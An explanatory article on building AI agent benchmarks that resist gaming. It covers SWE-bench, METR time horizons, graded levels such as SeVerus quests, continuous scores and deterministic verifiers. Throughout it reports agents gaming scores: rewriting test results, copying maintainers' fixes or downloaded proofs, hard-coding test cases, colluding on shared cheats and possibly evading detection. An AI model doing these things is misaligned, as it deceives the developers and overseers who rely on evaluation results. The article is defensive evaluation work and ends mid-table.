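# Designing capability benchmarks for AI agents that resist gaming and reward hacking

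## What an agent benchmark is and how its score can be gamed

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for testing AI *agents*, which are language models that work over many steps using tools such as a command line or a web browser. An agent might have to repair a program, change a booking on a mock airline site or find a weakness in a server. Software then scores the result. Companies and investors use these scores to choose between models, and developers use them to track progress.

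Benchmark scores can be wrong because an agent that can repair a program can often also work out how the repair will be tested, and pass the test without fixing the program. SWE-bench, probably the most widely cited coding benchmark for agents, had this problem, and its tasks are simple enough to follow from start to finish.

### One task from instruction to score

SWE-bench takes its tasks from real bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A similar task might involve a date-handling library that crashes on 29 February 2000. The agent is given the text of the bug report and asked to fix the bug.

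The *environment* is what the agent has to work with: a copy of the library's code, the programs needed to run it, and whatever network access the designer left open. It usually sits in a container, a sealed-off space on a computer that the tester can discard afterwards. The *harness* is the software that runs the agent. It sends the instruction to the model, carries out each command the model issues, returns the output, and collects the changed files. A *trial* is one attempt by one agent at one task, and its *transcript* is the record of everything the agent did and received. In an honest trial, the transcript would show the agent reproducing the crash, finding the faulty leap-year rule, correcting it, and running the library's tests.

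The *verifier* is the program that scores the agent's work. In SWE-bench, it applies the agent's patch (a set of changes to the code) and runs a suite of tests. *Hidden cases* are test inputs that count towards the score but that the agent cannot see or query. The *pass rate* is the share of trials the verifier accepts, and it is normally the figure developers publish.

The task's author also needs a *reference solution*, a correct solution that shows the task can be solved. In SWE-bench, this is the fix that the library's maintainers made. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends a reference solution that runs automatically, to check the task's set-up. The paper calls this an "Oracle solver", although "oracle" can also mean the verifier.

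SWE-bench's verifier ran the tests in the same container as the submitted code and read the results there. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that a submission could alter those results and so pass almost every task without fixing anything. To prevent this, a designer has to score the submission somewhere its code cannot reach, and transfer only the files on a fixed list, called the *output specification*.

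That was a demonstration by researchers, but a different weakness inflated a score that a developer had published. The developer of the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. According to Wang and colleagues, the model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying the maintainers' fix from the project's version history, which was still in the environment. Deleting that part of the history removes the need to rely on the agent not looking at it. Without the copied answers, the score falls to about 61%. This is the *solve rate*, the share of trials that the verifier accepts and in which the agent did not cheat.

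### What counts as reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means earning the score without doing the intended task, and an *exploit* is one particular way of doing so. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking in nearly the same way, and *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes shortcuts that meet a task's formal requirements but violate its objective.

Organisations that test models professionally tend to define "cheating" by the task's rules instead. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines it as taking a shortcut to the goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or forbidden by the rules. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, counts both exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment and using strategies that the task disallows.

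The two kinds of definition usually pick out the same trials, but not always. An agent might use a forbidden tool to study the date library and then repair the library properly, which breaks a rule but produces a working library. An agent might also break no rule and still score points it didn't earn. Zhu and colleagues found this in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents that includes some requests the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. A dummy agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Intent is a poor test of gaming because a misunderstanding inflates a score as much as a deliberate trick does, and AISI applies its label without implying intent.

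Some problems related to reward hacking need different remedies. *Contamination* means that the answer was in the model's training data. A contaminated agent may write the correct fix from memory, and its transcript can look like the work of a skilled programmer. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, searched the logs of its own agent evaluations and reported cases of "solution contamination" alongside "grader gaming". Contamination found in a log must have reached the agent during the run, so CAISI is using the term more broadly.

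In an ordinary failure, the agent tries to repair the library but gets it wrong, and the verifier rejects the patch. Sometimes the verifier accepts the faulty patch because no test covers the case the agent missed. A wrong submission that the verifier accepts is called a *false pass*, and it can happen without hacking. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that found agents had passed without a correct patch on 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench whose tests people had checked by hand.

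An agent may also find a legitimate solution that the author did not foresee. For example, it might replace the library's whole calendar routine where the maintainers changed one line. If the dates are now right and nothing else broke, the agent did the task. A verifier that rejects the patch because it differs from the reference solution has produced a *false fail*. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* recounts that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified partly because many of its tasks might reject a correct solution.

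### Two hard cases

If the instruction allows web search, an agent might find the maintainers' fix online and apply it. AISI lists searching for existing solutions as a known form of cheating. NIST, the US standards institute, reports that the evaluation company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers with a search tool. Roth and colleagues planted solution files in the environments of simple games and counted reading them as a hack, because the agent retrieved an answer it should have computed. But those files were hidden, unlike a public web page, and a programmer at work who found that somebody had already fixed the bug would be right to use the fix.

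Whether an agent hacks a debugging benchmark by looking up a bug's published fix depends on the instructions. If they allowed unlimited search, the agent followed them, and the designer made the mistake of trying to measure debugging with a task that can be completed by searching. If they ruled out published solutions to the bug, looking one up is a hack. The case is harder when the agent finds the benchmark's own answer file and no rule mentions it, but calling this a hack seems right because real bugs don't come with an answer key. In all these cases, a pass is weak evidence of debugging ability, which is a good reason to decide what is allowed before release and block the relevant pages.

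The other case is a program that hard-codes the public test cases. Suppose the task is to write a function that gives the weekday of any date, and the instructions include ten dates with their weekdays as examples. The agent submits a function that stores only those ten answers. This is reward hacking even though the agent broke no explicit rule and touched only its own file, because the function was supposed to handle any date.

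A program can legitimately store its answers. A function that gives the number of days in a month may hold a table of twelve entries and a rule for February, because that covers every possible input. The test is whether the program works on inputs the agent never saw. Checking it only on the public cases means assuming that they represent all the others, and hidden cases remove the need for that assumption. The ten-date function fails on hidden cases, so the trial becomes an attempted hack that earned nothing. AISI's figures would include it because they count attempts, but a pass rate would not reveal it.

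### Task validity and outcome validity

The agent that copied a published repair and the agent that stored ten answers both passed without showing the ability in question, but the benchmark failed at different points. Zhu and colleagues have names for the two points. A benchmark has *task validity* if an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure. It has *outcome validity* if a pass means that the agent did the task, and a fail that it did not. Together they form a chain:

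ability ⇔ task done ⇔ verifier accepts

Each link can fail in either direction. The examples below all come from Zhu and colleagues, who cite earlier work for some of them.

| Broken link | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task validity | An agent without the ability completes the task | KernelBench, a test of writing fast code for graphics chips, left correct answers in memory that an agent's code could read |
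| Task validity | An agent with the ability cannot complete it | Mock websites in WebArena limited how often an agent could make requests, which blocked some tasks |
| Outcome validity | False pass | Thin testing in KernelBench overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points |
| Outcome validity | False fail | Unstated assumptions about the format of answers lowered measured performance by 5.3% |

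SWE-bench had breaks in both links. When a submission rewrote the test results, outcome validity failed because the verifier accepted a library that was still broken. When the agent copied the old repair, the library did work, so the verifier was right to accept it. A better verifier would not have helped in that case, because the fault was in the environment, which let the agent solve the task by copying. Contamination breaks the same link, but its source is outside the benchmark.

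Flaws in task validity and flaws in outcome validity are both common. Zhu and colleagues found each in seven of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed.

### How often agents do it

Agents hack benchmarks without being prompted to. In 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's model o3 had reward-hacked in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. A participant in a BlueDot AI safety course who tried to reproduce the result singled out o3 for often "solving" tasks by exploiting details of the evaluation. Wang and colleagues give the figure as more than 30% for o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but one model's rate on one benchmark can't support a claim that broad.

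METR has since found similar behavior in newer systems. Its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them, or to appear to. On the hardest tasks, 16% of successful runs involved cheating, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier 30.4%, which is a share of all of o3's runs on one benchmark, because it counts only successful runs and comes from different tasks.

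A month later METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run on the same harness. METR measures ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when cheating runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because no data remained for several of the long tasks. METR regarded none of these estimates as robust.

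The long tasks are missing for a reason that probably applies to other benchmarks. Roth and colleagues tested five models on three puzzle games and found that most of the models hacked steadily more as the puzzles got harder. Hacks will therefore tend to be concentrated in the hardest tasks, which a benchmark needs to tell strong agents apart. Explicitly banning hacking in the prompt lowered the rate in all five models but did not bring it to zero.

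*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report in December that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But METR had warned in June that a sharp drop in visible misbehaviour could also mean that models had learned to evade detection. A benchmark also has to resist gaming by every model run on it, including those from developers who have made less progress.

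### Three strengths of attacker

How well a benchmark resists gaming depends on what the attacker knows. The weakest attacker sees only the task's instruction, environment and tools. An agent in a normal trial is in this position, and METR's figures show that this is often enough to game the score.

A stronger attacker also has a list of exploits that worked on other benchmarks or on an earlier version of this one. The list is useful because designers repeat one another's mistakes. Wang and colleagues sorted past incidents into eight recurring classes of design flaw.

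The strongest attacker can read the verifier's source code. BenchJack, an auditing system that Wang and colleagues built, has this access and the list of flaw classes. It studies the benchmark's code, marks each place where the verifier handles something the agent controls, and builds an exploit based on what it finds. The exploit may use only what an agent could observe and do in a real run, so if it works, ordinary agents could have exploited the same weakness. BenchJack found a working exploit for each of the ten benchmarks it audited.

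Many benchmarks publish their code, and agents can get better at gaming a benchmark as they work, so it is risky to design for the weakest attacker and rely on keeping the verifier secret. GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite. In Roth and colleagues' experiments, models with a memory that lasted from game to game often needed several games to discover the planted exploit, but after using it once they nearly always used it again. In an August report on an incident at OpenAI, METR (2026) described agents that each began with little more than a task, but shared a message board and worked together on general-purpose cheats for a benchmark.

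A tester can measure resistance at each strength by the *attack success rate*, the share of deliberate attempts to cheat that earn the target score. This rate means little unless the tester also states what the attacker knew. Zero successes by agents that had read the verifier is much stronger evidence of resistance than zero by agents that saw only the task.

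## Arranging tasks in graded levels

Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks, five easy and five hard. One agent passes all the easy tasks and none of the hard ones. Another passes three easy tasks and two hard ones. Both have a pass rate of 50%, although the first agent has a clear limit and the second has an odd record worth investigating. The pass rate also depends on the mix of tasks. If the designer adds ten more easy tasks and the first agent passes them all, its pass rate rises to 75%, though the agent has not improved.

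A designer who sorts tasks into levels of increasing difficulty can report the level at which an agent stops succeeding, and adding easy tasks doesn't change that level. Success should also fall as the level rises, so reviewers need an explanation when it doesn't, and cheating is one possibility. Both uses depend on the higher levels being harder, and each way of grading tasks gives a different reason to believe that they are.

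### Human completion time

The best-known scale grades each task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR uses this scale for its time horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Task length here measures difficulty, not how long the agent takes. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

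METR pays professionals to attempt its tasks, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each agent then makes six runs at every task, and METR fits a curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time, and α and β are numbers fitted to that agent's results. Each doubling of the task's length lowers the left-hand side (the log-odds of success) by β. At even odds the left-hand side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2 to the power α/β. If α is 3, β is 0.5 and t is in minutes, the horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. The same agent has about a 38% chance on a task of 128 minutes, and its 80% horizon is only about nine minutes.

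A model with a two-hour horizon may consistently succeed at some two-hour tasks and consistently fail at others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human completion time therefore ranks tasks by difficulty well on average, but is quite unreliable for individual tasks.

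Human completion time also predicts difficulty better in some ranges than in others. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and estimated from the data how difficulty for an AI rises with human time. It hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Separate levels for 5-minute and 20-minute tasks would therefore have roughly the same difficulty.

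The top of the scale has too few tasks, and too few measured human times for them. In January, METR (2026) reported that 31 of the 228 tasks were eight hours or longer, and that only five of those had measured times, while the rest had estimates. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Small choices in the analysis also matter more for long horizons. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

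The trend in time horizons is more robust than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis while treating the human completion times as uncertain. The time it takes horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed much more, rising by 28–47% when the analysis accounted for people who had tried a task and failed. The stable trend is therefore little help to someone choosing between two models this year, who needs the horizons.

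METR's newest estimates rest on a harder set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the update in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff had to score the results themselves, and they judged none of the evaluations useful. Extending a scale based on human completion time to longer tasks may therefore mean giving up automated scoring, which is a real drawback for a benchmark that has to resist gaming.

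### Number of steps and tools

Timing professionals is expensive, and counting steps is a cheap alternative. GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants that Mialon and colleagues published in 2023, has three levels. First-level questions need at most one tool and generally no more than five steps. Second-level questions need roughly five to ten steps and a combination of tools, such as a web browser and a program for reading spreadsheets. Third-level questions can require any number of steps and tools.

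A question writer can count the steps while solving the question, so assigning it a level takes almost no extra work. But the count describes only one person's route. An agent that writes a short script may need one step where the question writer needed ten, and an agent that finds the answer on a web page can skip them all. The count works best as a first guess at difficulty, which the designer then checks against the results of real agents.

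### Amount of help

Another approach keeps the task the same and changes how much help the agent gets. CyberGym, a security benchmark from 2025, asks agents to reproduce known flaws in real software. At level 0, the agent gets only the program's source code. Level 1 adds a written description of the flaw, level 2 adds a record of the crash it causes, and level 3 adds the developers' fix. Higher levels are therefore easier in CyberGym but harder in GAIA, so anyone comparing levels across benchmarks has to check how each one orders them.

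Grading tasks by how much help the agent gets makes failures easier to explain than grading them by how long they take people. When an agent passes with the description and fails without it, the designer knows what the agent lacked, because nothing else changed. A one-hour task and a four-hour task differ in many ways, so when an agent fails only the longer one, the designer can't tell which difference was responsible.

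*SEVERUS* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) took this idea much further. SeVerus builds tasks from programs that come with a mathematical proof that they work. The programs are written in the language Rust, and a tool named Verus checks the proofs. A long proof relies on *lemmas*, smaller statements that the programmer proves separately. SeVerus removes parts of a finished proof, level by level, for the agent to rebuild.

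Each lemma in a level is *proved*, *admitted* or *hidden*. A proved lemma comes with its statement and proof, and the agent can rely on it. An admitted lemma comes with only its statement, and the agent must supply the proof. A hidden lemma is not given at all, so the agent has to work out for itself what it needs to prove. One of the paper's examples is a short function that checks whether a list is in ascending order with no value appearing more than twice. Its proof uses 17 lemmas, and SeVerus turns it into a *quest* of 24 levels. At level 1, only one lemma lacks its proof. At level 22, the agent must prove both of the lemmas that the function uses directly, without being given a third lemma that both depended on. At level 24, every lemma is hidden and the agent has only the function and its specification.

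A program generates the levels by following the dependencies between lemmas. It produced 819 quests with 10,095 levels from six open-source projects.

### Finding an agent's level without testing all of them

There are too many levels to test each one, and an agent's results vary between attempts, so a single attempt at a level is unreliable. Silva and colleagues therefore use a noisy binary search to find the highest level that the agent solves more often than not. The agent starts near the middle of the quest and gets up to three attempts at that level, with the majority result deciding whether it passes. The search then moves to the upper half of the remaining levels if the agent passes and to the lower half if it fails.

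Take the quest of 24 levels and an agent whose true limit is level 14. The search might go like this:

| Step | Level tested | Majority result | Where the limit can still be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | solved | 12 to 24 |
| 2 | 18 | failed | 12 to 17 |
| 3 | 15 | failed | 12 to 14 |
| 4 | 13 | solved | 13 or 14 |
| 5 | 14 | solved | 14 |

For a quest of n levels, the search needs at most 3 × ⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉ attempts, where the brackets mean rounding up. The formula uses n + 1 because the agent may fail every level, so a quest of 24 levels has 25 possible answers. Log₂ 25 is about 4.6, which rounds up to 5, so the search takes at most 3 × 5 = 15 attempts, compared with 72 for three attempts at every level. The saving grows with the number of levels. The longest quest has 894 levels and needs at most 30 attempts.

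Three attempts can give a misleading majority, though. At a level the agent solves 90% of the time, it fails most of the three attempts in only about 3% of cases, but at a level it solves 60% of the time, this happens in 35% of cases. The search never goes back to correct such errors, so its result is dependable when the success rate drops sharply from one level to the next but unreliable when the rate declines gradually.

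### Combining quests into one score

Silva and colleagues combine the quests in a Reliable Level Score. They add up the highest level the agent reliably solves in each quest and divide by the total number of levels. If an agent reliably reaches level 4 of 4 in one quest and level 10 of 40 in another, its score is (4 + 10) / (4 + 40) = 14/44, or about 32%. A plain average of the two quests would be (100% + 25%) / 2 = 62.5%. Most quests are short and agents often finish them, so a plain average would hide how agents perform on the long ones.

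The choice makes a large difference to the published result. Silva and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on a sample of 60 quests, and it solved the final level in 52 of them. It completed an average of 90% of each quest, but its Reliable Level Score was 35% because all eight unfinished quests had at least 86 levels. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, finished 49 quests and also scored 35%.

Both descriptions are correct, but the lower one depends heavily on a single quest. The longest quest accounts for 894 of the sample's 2,784 levels, almost a third, and GPT-6 Sol reached only level 23. Without that quest, its score would be about 51%. The formula treats every level as a separate task, but neighbouring levels often overlap. In one quest, from a project called TLA-RS, every level from 112 to 223 requires the same three difficult lemmas, so an agent that can't prove them loses credit for the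 same failure more than a hundred times. It would be sensible to publish the number of quests finished next to the Reliable Level Score, and to cap the weight of any one quest.

### Do the levels get harder?

The search and the score both assume that difficulty rises with the level, but a later level can be easier. An agent must prove an admitted lemma exactly as stated. Hiding the lemma takes away help, but it also lets the agent substitute an easier lemma that serves the same purpose.

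Silva and colleagues therefore tested the assumption on the longest quest from each of the six projects, using GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They picked up to 35 evenly spaced levels in each quest and gave each agent one attempt per level, starting from the easiest. After an agent failed four levels in a row, they skipped ahead to six levels spread over the rest of the quest to check whether it could still solve any. The agents failed 40 of the 42 attempts after these skips. With the six quests pooled, all three agents succeeded less often and cost more at higher levels, and chance alone would produce trends that strong less than once in a thousand times.

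TLA-RS was the exception. GPT-6 Sol solved every level it tried up to 112, failed the next four it tried, and then solved two more, the higher of them level 218. GPT-6 Luna alternated between success and failure from level 84 to level 223. The three lemmas explain most of this, because where every level requires them, all of Luna's failures were failures to prove those three. Luna's chance of success stayed near one half for over a hundred levels, so it had no sharp limit. The search put Sol's limit at level 104 and Luna's at 108, but it could have given almost any answer within a range of about 100 levels.

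The levels of SeVerus form a scale with one long stretch where the success rate stays flat, much as METR's does between 2 and 30 minutes. Other designers can borrow the test more easily than the benchmark. A few dozen attempts, spread evenly over the proposed levels, are enough to show roughly where success falls. Designers should merge levels that have the same success rate.

### Milestones within one long task

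Some tasks are so long that nearly every agent fails them, and a pass rate of zero doesn't measure how close each one came. A full attack on a *cyber range*, a mock computer network where testers can safely stage attacks, may take dozens of steps. Testers usually mark out *milestones*, such as getting into a first machine, getting from there into a second, and reaching a protected database. AISI, for example, counts how many steps of a simulated attack an agent completes. An agent that reaches the sixth of ten milestones has done better than one that reaches only the second, even if neither finishes.

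Unlike levels, milestones have to be passed in order, so if an agent gets stuck at the third, the tester can't learn whether it could have managed the fourth. The number of milestones passed measures how far the agent got before its first serious obstacle, and one unusually hard early step can give agents with very different abilities the same score. A tester can get around this by starting some trials from a later milestone, with the earlier work already done.

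Milestones are also based on the task author's route, but an agent may reach the database by another route without touching the second machine. It should get credit for the database and every milestone before it, or the verifier will mark down a better solution. Each milestone therefore needs evidence that an agent can get only by reaching it, because an agent that can guess or copy the evidence for the last milestone gets credit for all the others too.

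### A continuous score

A continuous score measures how good the result is, without steps or levels. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) uses one for 26 engineering tasks, ranging from speeding up a database to designing an electric aircraft. Agents get 4 to 18 hours per task. None of the tasks has a pass mark, because a database that is already correct, for example, can still be made faster.

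Each task has three fixed points. The *floor* is the reward for a submission that is missing, invalid or against the rules. The *baseline* is the reward for the starting solution that every agent receives. The *ceiling* is an estimate of the best that current technology could achieve. For a reward r, a baseline b and a ceiling c, the published score is

(r − b) / (c − b)

with anything below 0 raised to 0 and anything above 1 cut to 1. If the baseline is 0.2 and the ceiling 1.0, a reward of 0.6 scores (0.6 − 0.2) / (1.0 − 0.2) = 0.4/0.8, or 50%. An agent that hands back the starting solution unchanged earns 0.2 and scores 0%.

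Subtracting the baseline score is a simple way to avoid giving agents credit for doing nothing. The dummy agent that passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks with empty responses would have scored zero if the benchmark had subtracted what an empty response earns. The subtraction would not have fixed the verifier, but it would have kept readers from mistaking the 38% for skill.

A continuous score also gives more information per trial. In the aircraft task, only one of 112 attempts reached the ceiling. With a pass mark at the ceiling, 13 of the 14 models would have tied at zero. Averaged over all tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 54.6% on the continuous scale, GPT-6 Astra 44.2% and the weakest model 1.1%.

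The weak point is the ceiling, because someone has to choose it. With a ceiling of 0.8 in the example above, the same reward of 0.6 would have scored 67%. Six of OWE-Bench's ceilings are exact answers, such as solving every chess puzzle, and are beyond dispute. Another six are estimated engineering limits, four add a margin to the best known result, eight come from a model or reference solution, and two are targets that Cole and colleagues chose. A score of 50% therefore represents a different achievement when the ceiling is an exact answer than when it is a guess. Cole and colleagues say that the scores compare the remaining room for improvement only roughly, and that they are not percentages of human ability.

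### Where difficulty should come from

It is easy to make a task that agents fail. Bercovich (2026) argues in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* that the difficulty should be conceptual, testing whether the agent can work out an approach and diagnose what is wrong when it doesn't work. Bercovich reviews tasks for Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and has seen many that are hard for worse reasons.

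A task can be difficult because of its format, its size or scarce resources. If an agent fails because it put a dollar sign in a field that should hold a plain number, the task has measured clerical care, which is useful but rarely what the benchmark claims to measure. Asking for a hundred images where ten would do makes the task longer without making it harder to understand. Bercovich considers scarce resources often unfair, because agents assume normal conditions unless told otherwise. Scarce resources also make results hard to reproduce, since a task that is only just possible on one machine may be impossible on an almost identical one.

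Size is the hardest factor to keep out of graded levels, because long tasks are usually big ones. METR counts only work that can't be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour problems in a row still count as a one-hour task. SeVerus does less well by this standard. Its deeper levels test whether an agent can find its own lemmas, but they also contain more lemmas, and Silva and colleagues found that agents tackled them with more small steps of the same kind. GPT-6 Sol's median attempt took 20 actions when there were one to three lemmas to rebuild, and 157 when there were 64 or more. Most of its failures came when it ran out of a fixed budget. At least some of the difficulty in the deepest levels of the longest quests therefore comes from the amount of work.

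Designers can't rely on their own sense of difficulty. A model can cross-reference a million lines of logs in seconds, which would take a person days, yet get stuck in an interactive text menu that a person would find straightforward. Bercovich describes runs in which GPT-5 opened a simple text editor and could not work out how to use it. Designers should instead run several capable agents on each task and read through the failed runs. Bercovich suggests batches of five. If all five runs fail because of an ambiguous sentence in the instructions, the task is unfair, and putting it at a high level would hide the fault.

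### Choosing tasks that current models fail

Designers who test tasks on agents are tempted to keep the ones the agents fail, and with good reason, since a benchmark that every model passes can't rank them. Cole and colleagues rejected the current version of a task if a frontier agent's average reward over three attempts reached two-thirds of the way from baseline to ceiling, which would be about 0.73 for a baseline of 0.2 and a ceiling of 1.0. Roughly 400 tasks passed the automated checks, and the reviewers accepted 26. Some tasks were rejected for being too easy, and others for faulty grading or openness to exploits.

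Such a filter most obviously lowers the scores. OWE-Bench's scores are low partly because its designers left out the tasks on which agents did well, as Cole and colleagues acknowledge. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 54.6% measures its performance on 26 unusually hard tasks and does not estimate how much ordinary engineering it can do.

Selection can also distort the ranking. Suppose two equally good models each solve half of the proposed tasks, independently of each other. If a designer keeps only the tasks the first model fails, that model scores zero on the finished benchmark and the second scores 50%. Real filters are milder, but they also lower the score of whichever model did the filtering. Cole and colleagues tried to spread this effect by using four models from two companies: GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the benchmark by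 ten points, is not one of the four. It is also newer than Fable 5.1 and may simply be better, but the benchmark alone can't show how much of its lead comes from the selection.

Broken tasks are a more serious problem for anyone worried about gaming, because agents fail them too. Suppose 20 of 400 proposed tasks are impossible to pass honestly because their verifiers reject correct work. The designer keeps every task that the test models fail, which are 40 sound tasks and all 20 broken ones. Broken tasks have gone from 5% of the proposals to a third of the benchmark, and an agent can pass them only by cheating. A designer who filters for difficulty should therefore demand more evidence that each remaining task can be solved, starting with a reference solution that passes.

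Keeping some easier tasks also helps. They cost little to run, show whether a weak model can do anything at all, and give evaluators a lower level to compare against when a model unexpectedly succeeds at a higher one.

### What the pattern of passes can reveal

Higher levels are harder for an agent that does the tasks as intended, but many exploits work equally well at every level. For example, an agent that can alter the test results can pass a task with a difficult bug as easily as one with a simple bug. If an agent's pass rate stays flat as difficulty rises, or if it passes level 20 after failing levels 8 to 12, it may be earning its score by some means other than doing the tasks.

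Copying also makes hard levels nearly as easy as easy ones, because an agent that has the whole proof can rebuild all of it with little more effort than a single lemma. In a preliminary run of SeVerus, before Silva and colleagues cut off internet access, GPT-6 Sol downloaded the original project in 11 attempts and copied its proofs. Those attempts were on the two projects that agents later found hardest. Reviewers should expect copying on the hardest tasks and be most suspicious of unexpected passes there.

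Passing a hard level after failing easier ones is far from proof of gaming, as TLA-RS shows. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna both passed levels above 200 after failing many lower ones, but their chance of success was near one half all the way up, which could explain the results without gaming. Chance alone often produces such reversals. If an agent has an even chance at each of five levels and tries each once, only six of the 32 equally likely sets of results have all the passes below all the failures. In the other 26, or 81%, the agent passes some level after failing an easier one. Reversals are even more common when levels are based on how long tasks take humans, since GPT-5 reliably solved some tasks and reliably failed others of about the same length.

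A regular pattern of results across levels doesn't show that an agent is honest, either. Roth and colleagues found that most models hacked more as the puzzles got harder. An agent that works honestly when it can and cheats when it is stuck will pass both the easy and the hard levels, so it will simply look strong. On a time-horizon chart, its cheating runs shift the curve to the right without standing out as odd.

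A reviewer who sees a suspicious pass can check it in several ways before making an accusation. The easiest is to repeat the trial, along with the lower levels that the agent failed. If the reversal was luck, it will probably go away. The reviewer can also look at how much effort the pass took. Among successful attempts in SeVerus, cost generally rose with the level, so an agent that solves the final level of a long quest in 20 actions has either found a remarkable shortcut or copied something. Where a reference solution exists, the reviewer can compare the agent's solution with it. Silva and colleagues found that GPT-6 Sol's successful proofs restated only 11% of the hidden lemmas, which is good evidence that it mostly wasn't reciting proofs from memory. In one project, Vest, the figure was 73%. Vest's quests are short and may leave little room for a different proof, but those are the passes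 to read first.

The binary search makes it harder to use the levels to catch cheating, because it assumes that they are in order and skips most of them. An agent that passes level 12 of 24 may never face levels 1 to 11, so nobody will know that it would have failed level 5. To catch such cases, a designer has to use some of the attempts that the search saved to spot-check a few levels well below the agent's limit, which it should pass, and a few well above it, which it should fail.

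## Building a deterministic verifier

Levels, milestones and continuous scores all depend on a verifier that gives the right verdict. A *deterministic* verifier always gives the same verdict on the same submission. This makes its mistakes repeatable, so a designer can find and fix them. It doesn't make the verdicts correct, since a program that accepts every submission is also deterministic.

A designer can build a verifier in five steps: describe the end result, list what must be true of it, choose evidence that an agent can't easily fake, write the checks, and compare them with the instruction line by line. One of Bercovich's tasks is a good example because its end result, a working copy of Windows XP, is hard for a program to examine.

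### From the end result to the checks

Bercovich asked the agent to install Windows XP on a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside the container. At the end, the machine had to be running and showing the login screen. It also needed an administrator account named tb-admin and remote access to its display, both directly and through a web page. Bercovich specified only this finished state and left the method to the agent, including the hard part, which was preparing an installation disc that would run without anyone clicking through the installer.

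The second step is to turn the description into true-or-false statements. This example needs at least five: the disk holds the right version of Windows, the machine has reached the login screen, the account exists, the display is reachable directly, and the display is reachable through the web page.

Next comes the evidence. An agent's report that it has finished costs nothing to write, and a log of its commands shows only what it tried. Bercovich took three kinds of evidence from the machine itself:

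- The verifier searched the virtual disk for 12 Windows files by their *hashes*. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and any change to the file changes it.
- It took a screenshot over the remote connection and compared it with reference pictures of the login screen. The measure was structural similarity, which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images, and the screenshot had to match by at least 85%.
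- It searched the disk for the picture that Windows stores with a user account, which was there only if the set-up scripts had run.

Each kind of evidence covers a weakness in another. The files could be on a disk that doesn't boot, and a screenshot alone doesn't prove that a real Windows installation produced the image. Faking all three would probably take an agent about as much work as installing Windows.

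A verifier should start from "fail" and change to "pass" only after every check has run and succeeded. Yin, Chen and colleagues audited the verifiers of several benchmarks for *VerifierBench* (2026) and had to drop 35 Terminal-Bench tasks because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. A missing or unreadable submission should also fail. If the verifier's own machine breaks down, there is no verdict, and the tester should score the saved files again. Terminal-Bench makes this possible by copying the finished files to a separate container for scoring, which also keeps the verifier out of the agent's reach.

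The last step is the comparison, shown here for the Windows task:

| Requirement | Evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Windows XP, 32-bit, Service Pack 3 | Hashes of 12 files | Little, if the files differ between versions |
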